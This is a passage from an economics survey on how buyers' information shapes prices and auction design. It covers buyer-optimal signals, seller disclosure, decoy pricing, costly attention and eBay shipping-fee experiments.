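In the last section, the buyer saw the price and then decided how much to find out. Often buyers learn first. For example, people read reviews before they go to a shop, and the shop sets its prices knowing roughly how much its customers have learned. A change in what buyers know can therefore change the price.

When the uniform buyer knows their value exactly, the seller earns 1/4 and the buyer 1/8. When the buyer knows only the distribution, the seller earns 1/2 and the buyer gets nothing. Some partly informative signals leave the buyer better off than full information does.

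### The best signal for the buyer

Suppose the buyer learns only whether their value is above 0.618. Their estimate is then 0.809 if it is and 0.309 if it isn't. The seller can charge 0.809 and sell 38 percent of the time, or charge 0.309 and always sell. Either price earns 0.309 on average. If the seller picks the lower price, the buyer's average surplus is 0.191.

Roesler (2014), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, studied buyers who can sort their possible values into only a limited number of categories. The best categories for the buyer always lead to a sale and make the seller indifferent between the low price and the higher ones. Having more categories helps the buyer. With three, a buyer whose value is uniformly distributed can get the price down to 0.275. But even a buyer with no limit on categories would not choose to learn everything, because the seller would then charge more.

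Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, found the best signal of any kind. The seller knows how the signal works but not what the buyer observed. Only the distribution of the buyer's estimate matters, so let G(s) be the probability that the estimate is at most s. The signal must be a garbling of the true value, meaning a blurred version of it. For the uniform buyer this requires the estimate to average 1/2 and

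∫₀ˣ G(s) ds ≤ x²/2 for every x between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side is the same integral for the true value, and the inequality ensures that the estimates are no more spread out than the true values.

For any signal, let π be the most the seller can earn. No price s earns more than π, so the buyer's estimate reaches s with probability at most π/s. Consider a new signal for which this probability is exactly π/s at every price from π up to some cap B, with B chosen to keep the average estimate at 1/2. Roesler and Szentes prove that the new signal is a garbling of the old one, so it is feasible too. Demand is now unit-elastic, so every price from π to B earns the seller π. The seller is therefore willing to charge π, at which the buyer always buys. The buyer gets 1/2 − π, the most possible when the seller earns π.

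It remains to find the smallest feasible π. The average estimate is π + π ln(B/π), which must equal 1/2. The garbling condition becomes

x − π − π ln(x/π) ≤ x²/2 for every x between π and B.

The smallest π that satisfies both is 0.2037, with B at about 0.87. The two sides of the inequality then touch at x ≈ 0.715, so a lower price would require estimates more spread out than the true values. The buyer's surplus is 0.296, more than twice the surplus under full information.

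The buyer benefits from this signal only because the seller has no reason to charge more. The signal does not improve the buyer's purchases. They buy whatever it shows, and about a fifth of the time the item is worth less to them than the price.

Roesler and Szentes also worked out every division of surplus that some signal can produce. For the uniform buyer, these are all the divisions in which the seller earns at least 0.204, the buyer gets at least zero, and the two together get at most 1/2. The best signal for the buyer is therefore also the worst for the seller.

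A buyer who already knows something has fewer signals to choose from, because they can't forget what they know. In *Interim Information Design*, Chopra and Ely (2026) study this case for an item worth either 0 or 1, and show that a better-informed buyer can face a higher price with no change in either side's surplus. Suppose the two values are equally likely and the buyer's estimate is 0.3 with probability 5/7 and 1 otherwise. The seller charges 0.3 and always sells. Now suppose the buyer has a little more information, so the estimate is 0, 1/3 or 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The seller can do no better than to charge 1/3 and sell 90 percent of the time. Revenue is still 0.3 and the buyer's surplus is still 0.2, because the higher price offsets the buyer's gain from avoiding some bad purchases.

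When several bidders face a seller who runs the optimal auction, they also have to weigh low prices against the item going to whoever values it most. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2024), in *Bidder-Optimal Information Structures in Auctions*, find that the signal that maximises the bidders' joint surplus reveals the lowest and highest values exactly. In between, bidders' estimates of their values follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a family that includes the unit-elastic pattern.

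### When the seller can't see how much the buyer has learned

The buyer-optimal signal works only if the buyer can commit to it. A buyer who expects a price of 0.204 would save 0.021 on average by checking whether the item is worth that much. A seller who suspected this would no longer want to charge the low price.

*Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) drops the commitment assumption. The buyer learns privately before seeing the price, and the seller sets the price without knowing what kind of signal the buyer chose. A car owner who has to bring the car in before a mechanic will quote a price is in this position.

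If learning is free, there are several equilibria, and the buyer and seller rank them the same way. In the best one, the buyer learns their value exactly and the price is 1/2. In the worst one, the buyer has the same signal as in Roesler and Szentes's solution, but the price is 0.715 instead of 0.204. The seller has no reason to change the price, because every price in a range that includes both earns the same revenue. The buyer would gain nothing by learning more, because the garbling condition binds at 0.715, so the signal never confuses a value below the price with one above it. At a price of 0.204, the buyer would want a different signal, so that price would not be an equilibrium.

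| What the uniform buyer knows | Price | Revenue | Buyer's surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Whether the value exceeds 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0.500 |
| Buyer-optimal signal, which the seller can see | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.296 | 0.500 |
| The same signal, hidden from the seller | 0.715 | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.244 |

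Ravid and colleagues prove that if more informative signals cost more, the outcome approaches the worst equilibrium, rather than the best one, as the cost shrinks to zero.

To see why, suppose the buyer could predict the price. They would pay only for a signal that showed whether to buy, since a more detailed one would cost more without changing the decision. That signal would leave them with one of two estimates of the item's value, and the seller would charge one of those estimates. At the lower price, the buyer would always buy, so the signal would not affect the decision. At the higher price, the buyer would gain nothing from buying. Either way the cost of the signal would be wasted, so a buyer who can predict the price doesn't learn. But the seller would charge an uninformed buyer 1/2, and at that price full information is worth 1/8, so the buyer would learn after all if information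 costs little.

In equilibrium, the seller randomises over a range of prices, and the buyer's estimates of the good's value spread over the same range. The seller will randomise only if all these prices earn the same, so demand must be unit-elastic. This holds however small the cost of learning becomes, and the only equilibrium with free learning that has unit-elastic demand is the worst one.

Both sides lose because the buyer can't see the price before investigating. In the last section, the seller posted the price first, and a small inspection cost left the outcome close to the one with full information. Here, a seller who could advertise a price before buyers investigate would earn 0.25 instead of 0.204.

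Ravid and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why experienced traders get better terms than novices who could easily look up the same facts. They cite O'Hara and colleagues (2018), who report that frequent traders get better prices for the same bond on the same day. That fits the theory, but dealers might also favour frequent traders to keep their business.

### What should a seller disclose?

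Sellers often control what buyers can find out. The owner of an oil field decides which tests bidders may run, and a website decides how much to tell advertisers about each visitor. If there is one buyer, whose value for the item is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the seller has no use for the item, the seller should disclose nothing and charge 1/2. If the seller values the item at 1/2 instead, it should reveal only whether the buyer's value exceeds 1/2 and charge 3/4. It then sells half the time at a profit of 1/4. Its average profit is 1/8, twice what it could earn from a fully informed buyer.

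When there are several buyers, the seller can find out who values the item most only if buyers learn something about their own values. Suppose two bidders' values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If both know their values, the best auction earns 5/12 on average. If neither knows anything about their own value, each is willing to pay 1/2, so the seller earns 1/2 but can't tell who values the item more. The seller can earn more by letting the first bidder learn only whether their value exceeds 1/2, then offering them the item for 3/4. If they decline, the seller offers it for 1/2 to the second bidder, who knows nothing. This earns 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8 on average. No scheme can earn more than 2/3, the average of the higher of the two values.

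Bergemann and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Information structures in optimal auctions*, show that the seller always does best by letting each bidder learn only which of a finite number of ranges their value falls in, using different ranges for different bidders, and making take-it-or-leave-it offers to them in turn.

### Charging for information

In Bergemann and Pesendorfer's model, the seller can't charge for information. Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, let the seller charge for it and reach the opposite recommendation, full disclosure. If bidders start out knowing nothing about their values, the seller can capture the whole surplus with an entry fee. For example, two bidders with independent values uniform on [0, 1] each expect a surplus of 1/6 from a second-price auction without a reserve. The seller can charge each of them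 1/6 before revealing their values and holding the auction. It collects 1/3 in fees and expects 1/3 from the auction, for a total of 2/3, which is the expected value of the item to the higher bidder.

A uniform fee works less well if buyers already have private estimates, because those with low estimates would refuse it. Suppose a single buyer estimates that a car is worth v to them, where v is uniform between 0 and 1. They haven't seen its colour, which will raise or lower their value by up to 1/2, with every amount equally likely. If the seller charges 1/2, they earn 1/4 on average whether they show the colour or hide it.

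Eső and Szentes's solution is a menu of call options. The buyer pays a fee now for the right to buy at a fixed strike price after seeing the colour. The seller's best strike price for a buyer with estimate v is (1 − F(v))/f(v), the amount that Myerson's formula subtracts from the value to get the virtual value. In this example it is 1 − v. The fee rises with v just fast enough that each buyer chooses the option meant for them, which gives the following menu.

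| Estimate | Fee now | Price after seeing the colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

This menu earns 13/48, or about 0.271. The seller could earn no more even if it observed the colour's effect on the buyer's value. Eső and Szentes prove this in general, provided that the new information doesn't matter more to buyers with higher estimates and that a second, similar condition holds. Under these conditions, buyers profit only from what they knew before the seller let them learn more.

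With several buyers, the menu becomes a "handicap auction". Each buyer first buys a price premium, and smaller premiums cost more. The seller then releases all its information and holds a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid plus their premium.

The drawback is that buyers must pay before they know what they are paying for. In the example with two uniform bidders, one always pays 1/6 and gets nothing. The theory assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and trust the seller to reveal what it promised.

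### Disclosure in second-price auctions

Websites that sell advertising space typically use a standard auction and don't charge separately for information. In *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022) study a second-price auction without a reserve price, where bidders start out uninformed and the seller treats them all alike. They find that the seller does best by telling bidders with low values exactly what their values are, and telling bidders with high values only that theirs are above a cutoff.

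A bidder with a high value usually wins and pays well below that value, so exact information about high values mostly benefits the winner. Suppose the seller instead pools high values, so that bidders in the pool can't tell exactly how high their own values are. If the two highest bidders are both in the pool, they make the same bid and the winner pays all of it, but the item may go to the one who values it less.

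To find the cutoff, let S(q) be the probability that the second-highest value lies in the bottom fraction q of the prior, and suppose the seller pools everything above that point. Write v for the value at the cutoff and m for the average value in the pool. Lowering the cutoff by a small amount dq has two effects. With probability S′(q)dq, the second-highest bidder moves into the pool and the price jumps from v to m. With probability 1 − S(q), that bidder was already in the pool, and the price falls by (m − v)dq/(1 − q) because the pool's average has dropped. Setting the gain equal to the loss, m − v cancels and leaves

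S′(q)(1 − q) = 1 − S(q).

With three bidders, S(q) = 3q² − 2q³, and the solution is q = 1/4. If values are uniform, the seller reveals values below 1/4 and pools the rest, which average 5/8. Revenue is 283/512, or about 0.553, compared with 1/2 under either full disclosure or none.

The cutoff depends on the number of bidders and not on the prior, the reverse of the optimal reserve price. With two bidders the seller should disclose nothing. As more bidders join, the cutoff rises so that the average number in the pool stays near two, falling from 2.25 with three bidders towards 1.79. The seller's gain does depend on the prior, and ranges from nothing to an arbitrarily large multiple of full-disclosure revenue.

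Bidders would prefer the reverse policy, which pools low values and reveals high ones. With three bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], pooling the values below 1/2 raises the bidders' joint surplus from 1/4 to 17/64 and cuts revenue from 1/2 to 15/32.

These calculations assume that bidders know nothing at the start. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, extends them to bidders who already know which of several ranges their value lies in. Suppose three bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each knows only whether their value is in the top quarter. The seller should then tell bidders with values below 3/8 their exact value, tell those between 3/8 and 3/4 only that they are in that range, and tell those in the top quarter nothing more. Expected revenue is about 0.509, compared with 0.453 if the seller tells bidders nothing.

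When bidders know only the range their value falls in, the seller can produce any distribution of bids that is more spread out than their current estimates and less spread out than the true values. If bidders have instead seen a noisy test, some of those distributions are impossible. For example, a bidder whose test result rules out any value above 0.6 will never expect 0.75, whatever further information the seller provides. The seller therefore has to work out which estimates are possible for each test result separately.

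### Bidders who check for themselves

Pooling also gives bidders a reason to investigate their own values. In *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (Tian, revised October 2026), each bidder can do so privately after receiving the seller's signal. A bidder chooses the probability e of learning their exact value and pays a cost that rises with e. The main example has three bidders with uniformly distributed values and a cost of e²/100, so learning the value for certain costs 0.01.

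Even this small cost undoes most of the gain from pooling. If the seller pools everything above 1/4, every bidder in the pool investigates fully and revenue falls back to 1/2. Tian shows that pooling the values between a and b changes revenue, compared with full disclosure, by

(a + b − 1)(b − a)³(1 − e)(2 − e)/4.

Pooling therefore raises revenue only if the middle of the pool is above 1/2, and the gain shrinks quickly as e rises. A wide pool leaves bidders more uncertain, so they investigate more. The best single pool starts at about 0.66 and earns less than 0.503, and bidders in it learn their values about two-thirds of the time. With two narrower pools, from 0.44 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1, pooled bidders learn their values just under half the time, and revenue is slightly higher, at about 0.5035. Tian doesn't identify the best policy, but the example proves that a single pool at the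 top is no longer always optimal.

Tian also proves that when values are 0 or 1 with equal probability, full disclosure is the only optimal policy with five or more bidders. This is weaker evidence against the original rule than the uniform example. With five bidders, the original rule pools roughly the top 42 percent of values, which here all equal 1, so it already amounts to full disclosure. In the uniform example, the change in the best policy comes entirely from bidders' own investigations.

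### Choosing the information and the menu together

*Screening with Persuasion* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) studies a seller who chooses both which product qualities to offer and how much buyers learn about their own tastes. Buyers initially know only the prior distribution of their tastes. The seller offers everyone the same menu and prices, and can't charge for information. The model is motivated by online platforms, which make personal recommendations but rarely set personal prices.

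As in the last section's example, a buyer with value v gets vq from quality q, which costs the seller q²/2. If v is uniform between 0 and 1 and buyers know their own v, the seller offers a continuous range of qualities and earns 1/12, or 0.083. A seller who controls what buyers learn about v can offer a single product of quality 2/3 at a price of 4/9 and recommend it to buyers whose value exceeds 1/3. Those buyers expect v to be 2/3, so they are just willing to pay the price. The seller earns 4/27, or 0.148, out of a maximum possible surplus of 1/6, or 0.167.

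Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best menu always has a finite number of items, even if values vary continuously. If a menu gave slightly different qualities to buyers in a narrow range of values, the seller could instead give them all the same quality and let them learn only that their value is in that range. Total surplus would fall very little, because each buyer's quality was already close to the best one for them. The surplus the seller has to leave to buyers would also fall, and for a narrow enough range it would fall by more.

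Pooling can be profitable even when there are few possible values. If the values are evenly spaced, pooling is always optimal once the entropy of the prior exceeds log₂ 9 (about 3.17 bits), the entropy of nine equally likely values. A single product is enough if the marginal cost of quality is convex and very high values are rare enough.

Like most work on disclosure, this example assumes that buyers can't investigate for themselves. Half of the buyers who receive the recommendation have values below 2/3 and lose money by following it. Learning their exact value before buying would be worth 1/18, or about 0.056, to each recipient, so the scheme would fail if they could find out for less.

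## Can a seller profit from prices that some buyers cannot read?

The buyers in the last two sections were unsure what the item was worth to them, but most could read its price at a glance. Many real prices are harder to read, such as a stereo's price given as a list of component prices, taxes and service fees. In *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model* (1991, journal version 1993), Rubinstein asks what a seller can gain when some buyers read such offers better than others.

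### A price that nobody pays

In Rubinstein's model, the item's value and cost depend on which of two states occurs, and only the seller learns the state. Suppose the states are equally likely and there are 100 buyers, each wanting one unit. In the low state, the item is worth 4 to every buyer and costs nothing to supply. In the high state, it is worth 10 to every buyer, the first 50 units cost 6 each, and every further unit costs 20. Before learning the state, the seller publicly commits to a price, or a random draw of prices, for each state. It must then serve every buyer who accepts the price.

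If all buyers read prices perfectly, they infer the same things from a price and make the same choice. In the high state the seller would like to sell 50 units at 10, but a price that attracts one buyer attracts all 100, and the seller would take in 1,000 and spend 1,300. The seller therefore does best to charge just under 4 in the low state and price everyone out in the high state, which earns almost 200 on average. Hiding the state by charging a single price just under 7, the average value, would earn only about 50.

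Now suppose that 60 of the buyers are unsophisticated. They can split the range of prices at only one point and decide whether to buy above it and whether to buy below it. The other 40 can split the range at two points, so they can buy at low and high prices and refuse the ones in between. The seller announces that the price will be 9.90 in the high state. In the low state, it will be 3.80 with probability 95 percent and 7 with probability 5 percent.

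The price of 7 is a decoy that the seller charges only when the item is worth 4, so anyone who pays it loses 3. Sophisticated buyers reject it and buy at 3.80 and 9.90. Unsophisticated buyers have to choose among simpler rules, none of which accepts both of those prices without also accepting 7.

| Rule | Buyer's average surplus | Who can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at 3.80 and 9.90, refuse 7 | 0.145 | Sophisticated buyers |
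| Buy only at 3.80 | 0.095 | Everyone |
| Always buy | 0.070 | Everyone |
| Buy only at 9.90 | 0.050 | Everyone |

The unsophisticated buyers therefore buy only at 3.80, and in the high state the seller has 40 customers. The seller's average profit is 258.5. If it shrinks the two discounts and the decoy's probability together, its profit approaches 200 + ½ × 40 × (10 − 6) = 280, which Rubinstein shows is the most it can earn.

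The extra 80 comes from selling 40 units in the high state to people who value them at more than they cost the seller. Confused and sophisticated buyers alike gain almost nothing, whether or not the seller uses a decoy. The seller needs the decoy only because it can't turn buyers away. If it could cap its sales at 50 units, it would earn almost 300 without confusing anyone, so Rubinstein has to assume that some institutional rule forbids a cap. The seller must also honor the draw when it comes up 7, although it then sells nothing and could have sold 100 units at 3.80.

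### Prices in two parts

Rubinstein's second version limits the calculations buyers can make. The seller splits the price into two parts, and buyers process it with perceptrons, simple computing units that Rubinstein borrowed from the literature on parallel computation. Each perceptron reads one or both parts and outputs a number. The buyer adds up these numbers and buys if the sum is below a threshold. Unsophisticated buyers can use only perceptrons that read one part (order one), while sophisticated buyers can also use perceptrons that read both (order two).

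In the high state the seller charges 4.95 + 4.95. In the low state it usually charges 1.90 + 1.90, but 5 percent of the time it charges 4.95 + 1.90 and another 5 percent of the time 1.90 + 4.95. A sophisticated buyer can follow the rule "buy if the two parts are equal", which avoids both decoys. An unsophisticated buyer has to score each part separately. Let f be the score for the first part, g the score for the second, and a the threshold. To copy the sophisticated rule, the buyer would need

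f(4.95) + g(4.95) < a and f(1.90) + g(1.90) < a,

f(4.95) + g(1.90) ≥ a and f(1.90) + g(4.95) ≥ a.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four scores sum to less than 2a, but adding those in the second line shows that they sum to at least 2a, so no such scores exist. Unsophisticated buyers can easily add up the total price, but they can't check one part against the other. They again settle for buying at 3.80, and the seller can again get as close as it likes to 280.

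### Limited buyers who plan perfectly

One weakness, which Rubinstein points out himself, is that his buyers can't classify prices finely yet choose the best available classification without error. To find it, an unsophisticated buyer has to work out the whole table above, and someone who can do that already knows that a price of 7 means the item is worth 4. The assumption makes most sense where planning is easy but carrying out the plan is hard, as for a shopper who settles on a simple rule at home and applies it in a hurry.

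The seller's profit depends heavily on this perfect planning, but buyers have little incentive to get it right. If the 60 unsophisticated buyers always bought, they would each lose only 0.025 on average compared with their best rule, but the seller's profit would fall from 258.5 to 36 because the seller would have to supply 100 units in the high state. The buyers' incentive weakens further as the seller's profit approaches its maximum. With prices of 9.99 and 3.98 and a decoy probability of 0.5 percent, profit is about 278, and a buyer who makes the same mistake loses only 0.0025.

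This objection applies to most models in which a buyer optimises within a limit, because modellers usually limit one step of the buyer's decision but not the step before it. The inattentive buyers described earlier, for example, choose exactly the right signal about their own value.

### Prices that follow a pattern

In *Modeling the Economic Interaction of Agents with Diverse Abilities to Recognize Equilibrium Patterns*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2003) study buyers who differ in how well they spot patterns in prices over time. In each period a seller offers an item that costs nothing to make. Before seeing the price, two buyers must decide whether to come to the market, which costs each of them 3. One buyer, a bargain hunter, could get the item elsewhere for 4, and the other could get it for 6. If the price never changes, the seller does best to charge 3, which attracts only the second buyer.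 A price of 1 would attract both but earn only 2.

Suppose the bargain hunter bases predictions on the last three prices and the second buyer on the last two. The seller commits to repeating the prices 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 5, 5, 5. Any three prices in a row determine the next one, but after any two in a row, 1 and 5 follow equally often. The second buyer therefore always expects to pay 3 on average and always comes. The bargain hunter comes only when the next price is 1, which is half the time. The seller earns an average of 3 from the second buyer and 0.5 from the bargain hunter, for a total of 3.5, and both buyers do as well as they did under the constant price. If the bargain hunter has a long enough memory, the seller can earn 3.6 by raising the high price to 6 and charging it 40 percent of the time.

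The scheme works only if the buyer with the better alternative is also better at reading the price pattern. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a constant price is optimal otherwise. They think these traits plausibly go together, since a sophisticated buyer is likely to have found better alternatives. In their model the buyer who can't read the pattern pays the high price, whereas in Rubinstein's earlier model only sophisticated buyers pay it.

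A limit on memory may also restrict buyers less than it seems to. Piccione and Rubinstein notice that someone can guess the next item in this eight-item pattern correctly three-quarters of the time by alternating between "low" and "high", remembering only their own last guess. In the pricing example, the second buyer could similarly come to the market every other period. If they started in step with the pattern, they would pay 2 on average instead of 3, and the seller's profit would fall to 1.5, half of what a constant price earns. The model excludes this because buyers may base their decisions only on past prices, but a buyer who stumbled on the habit would have good reason to keep it.

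### Does competition help inattentive buyers?

Rubinstein's seller announces its pricing policy and sticks to it. Many sellers can't commit in this way, so a buyer who doesn't read their prices carefully risks being overcharged. Cusumano, Fabbri and Pieroth (2024), in *Competing to Commit*, study two firms selling the same product to a buyer whose payoff falls by k per unit of entropy when she studies their offers. The paper compares independent pricing with collusion.

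The simplest case is a product that everyone knows is worth 1 and that costs nothing to make. A buyer who allocates attention optimally is less likely to buy from a firm as its price rises, but this response is weaker when k is large. If a firm sells with probability b, its most profitable price is k/(1 − b). Colluding firms act as a single seller, so if the buyer always bought, b would be 1 and the price would have no limit. The buyer must therefore sometimes refuse. In equilibrium the price is 1 and the buyer accepts with probability 1 − k.

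Competing firms can each sell half the time, so the buyer can always buy from one or the other. The formula then gives a price of 2k, as long as 2k is at most 1. When k is above 1/2, the price is 1 and each firm sells with probability 1 − k.

| Attention cost, k | Colluding firms' joint profit | Competing firms' price | Chance of a sale under competition | Competing firms' joint profit | Buyer's surplus under competition |
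|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 40% | 0.40 | 0 |

In this example, competing firms jointly earn more than colluding ones whenever k is above 1/3. Colluding firms can't credibly promise a fair price, so the buyer often walks away. Competition makes low prices believable because each firm would gain by undercutting the other, so the buyer buys more often. Once k reaches 1, trade collapses with or without competition.

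Cusumano and colleagues prove that competition raises firms' profits when attention costs are sufficiently high, whatever the distribution of quality, provided that trade is still possible. If the buyer is unsure of the quality, competition also raises profits when attention costs are close to the point where trade collapses. Adding a third or fourth firm can raise total profits in the same way. However, there is always another equilibrium in which the buyer expects to be overcharged and never buys, and competition does not rule it out.

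### Shipping charges on eBay

Most field evidence on prices that buyers misread concerns charges they may not notice, which are simpler than decoys. A bidder on eBay who values a CD at $12 should bid up to $12 if shipping is free and up to $8 if it costs $4, so the seller collects the same total either way. Hossain and Morgan (2006), in *Plus Shipping and Handling*, tested this by selling 40 new music CDs and 40 new Xbox games. They kept the lowest possible total price at $4 or $8 and varied how much of it was shipping. For each title, they tossed a coin to decide which version's auction would end on a Monday, and the other ended on the Tuesday.

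| Items | Opening bid + shipping, low-shipping version | Opening bid + shipping, high-shipping version | Average revenue gain from high shipping | Pairs in which high shipping earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | $4 + $0 | $0.01 + $3.99 | $1.79 (21%) | 9 of 10 |
| Xbox games | $4 + $0 | $0.01 + $3.99 | $0.71 (2%) | 7 of 10 |
| CDs | $6 + $2 | $2 + $6 | None | 4 of 10 |
| Xbox games | $6 + $2 | $2 + $6 | $4.11 (11%) | 10 of 10 |

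The $1.79 figure excludes one CD that didn't sell. In the third row, two of the ten titles sold in neither version and the other eight split evenly. If the extra revenue measures how much of the charge bidders ignored, they ignored nearly half of it in the first row, less than a fifth in the second, none in the third and all of it in the fourth. Ten pairs per row are too few to tell whether these differences are real.

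An earlier version of the paper, *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, considers several explanations. Some bidders may overlook shipping, which eBay displayed less prominently than the current bid. Alternatively, bidders may keep a separate mental account for shipping and object only when it exceeds the usual amount. At the time, shipping usually cost $3 to $4 for a CD and $5 to $6 for an Xbox game. A $6 charge would therefore have looked high only for a CD, which fits the third row.

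Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, varied both the size of the shipping charge and whether the listing disclosed it. Raising a hidden charge increased revenue, and changes in the number of bidders didn't explain the increase. According to the working-paper version, the effect disappeared both when the listing stated the charge and after eBay began to display shipping fees prominently. This is evidence that bidders overlooked the charge rather than that they used mental accounting, since a bidder with separate mental accounts for the item and the shipping would still treat the two parts of the price differently after seeing both.

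Brown and colleagues also found that a seller with a low shipping charge does better to disclose it. This suggests that at least some bidders assume a typical charge when they don't see one, and bid more when they learn the charge is lower. If they all took a hidden charge to be zero, disclosure could only lower their bids.

Einav, Kuchler and colleagues (2011), in *Learning from Seller Experiments in Online Markets*, measured the effect on a much larger scale. They found 6,655 cases in which an eBay seller had listed the same item repeatedly with different shipping fees, 117,202 listings in all. Each extra dollar of shipping lowered the winning bid by only 70 to 80 cents. But free shipping raised the total price by about $3 compared with a small fee, so a seller who charged less than about $10 would have earned more by charging either nothing or much more. Part of the $3 may come from eBay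 ranking listings with free shipping higher in its search results.

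## Why does bidding one's value stop being a dominant strategy when values are costly to learn?

A second-price auction is easy for a bidder who knows what the item is worth to them, because they can bid that amount and ignore everyone else. A bidder who must spend resources to learn their value first has to decide whether to learn it, and the right decision depends on what the rivals do. Sandholm (2000), in *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions*, listed this among the auction's weaknesses for software bidders, because they would still have to speculate about their rivals.

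### To inspect or not to inspect

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only bidders in a second-price auction without a reserve. Their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each can pay 0.08 before bidding to inspect the item and learn their own value. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2007), in *Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions*, prove that risk-neutral bidders with independent private values should bid their best estimate of their value. A bidder who doesn't inspect should therefore bid 1/2, the average value, so Ann and Ben only have to decide whether to inspect.

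| Who inspects | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.333 |
| Only Ann | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Only Ben | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

If Ben doesn't inspect, Ann should, because she gets 0.045 instead of nothing. If Ben does inspect, Ann does better by bidding 1/2 without inspecting, because she then wins only when his value is low, and so gets a low price without paying for an inspection. The same pattern holds at any inspection cost between 1/24 and 1/8. Below 1/24, Ann should inspect whether or not Ben does, provided he bids sensibly. Even then, inspecting isn't a dominant strategy, because if Ben always bid 1, Ann would be paying for information she couldn't use.

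If Ann and Ben can't agree on who inspects, they may both randomise, and in that equilibrium each inspects 54 percent of the time. Both inspect 29 percent of the time, and neither does 21 percent of the time. Total surplus, including the seller's revenue and net of inspection costs, averages 0.524, compared with 0.545 when exactly one of them inspects. Thompson and Leyton-Brown suggest that the seller could signal to each bidder whether to inspect. In this example that would lower revenue slightly, from 0.389 to 0.375, which they consider a quirk of having only two bidders.

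When many bidders take part, most stay uninformed. In Thompson and Leyton-Brown's main example, each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If one group inspects and the rest bid 1/2, a bidder in the group profits only when their value is 1 and everyone else's in the group is 0, so each additional inspection halves the chance of a profit. At an inspection cost of 0.01, no more than five bidders inspect, however many take part, and revenue stops rising at about 0.91 once there are seven bidders. Cutting the cost to 0.0001 raises that limit only to twelve.

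The same difficulty arises when information is free but limited. Suppose Ann and Ben can each ask one free question of the form "is my value above q?" If both choose q = 1/2, each gets 0.125 on average. If one asks about 1/3 and the other about 2/3, each gets 0.148. The two ways of assigning these questions are the only equilibria in which neither bidder randomises, so again the bidders must settle on who asks which question.

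### Why a sealed bid can't replace an auction in stages

Suppose the seller instead offers the item to Ann for 1/2 and, if she refuses, to Ben for 1/2. At an inspection cost of 0.08, this price lies between the inspection thresholds derived earlier, 0.4 and 0.6, so each buyer inspects when offered the item and expects a net gain of 0.045. Ben inspects only if Ann refuses, which happens half the time.

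The seller could not get the same result by asking both buyers for their values at the start and making the decisions on their behalf, even though the revelation principle implies that this should work. Ben would have to inspect before he knew whether the item was still for sale. His inspection would be useful only half the time, so it would be worth 0.0625, less than its cost, and he would not inspect. Ascending auctions are hard to reduce to one stage for the same reason, because a bidder can wait to see how many rivals drop out before paying to learn more. In *Optimal auction design for agents with hard valuation problems* (2000), rising prices help bidders decide which of them should investigate.

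Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, show that a formal version of the principle still holds if bidders report much more than a value. Each bidder would have to report the problem that determines their value, their methods for solving it and the cost of using those methods. The seller would then work out the value and charge the bidder for doing so. In one of their examples, a delivery company bidding for an extra job has to plan its routes with and without the job to find out what it would cost, and planning routes gets very hard as deliveries multiply. The seller would have to solve this problem for every bidder.

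The revelation principle can also fail because reporting uses resources. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, study games in which players choose computer programs and their payoffs fall with the resources these programs use. In one example, two players each hold a long string of bits. The strings are either identical or differ in all but at most k places. The players win if they correctly guess which and each send at most k + 1 bits. They can do this by each sending the first k + 1 bits to a mediator, who compares them, because strings that are not identical must differ in at least one of those places. Sending the whole string would break the limit, so no mechanism in which players report everything they know can reproduce this equilibrium.

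### Larson and Sandholm's impossibility theorem

Some bidders may be able to investigate their rivals as well as themselves. Larson and Sandholm (2005), in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, give four properties that they think an auction for such bidders should have:

- **Strategy-dependent:** every bidder can change the outcome in at least some circumstances.
- **Preference formation-independent:** the seller takes no part in working out what the item is worth to a bidder.
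- **Deliberation-proof:** in equilibrium, no bidder spends resources on finding out a rival's value.
- **Non-misleading:** in equilibrium, no bidder acts in a way that would convince an observer that the bidder's true value is impossible. A bidder with a value of 5 may let others think it is at least 3, but may not claim that it is 8.

A seller can easily achieve the last three properties together by ignoring the bidders and giving the item away at random. Larson and Sandholm proved that no mechanism has all four properties in every setting.

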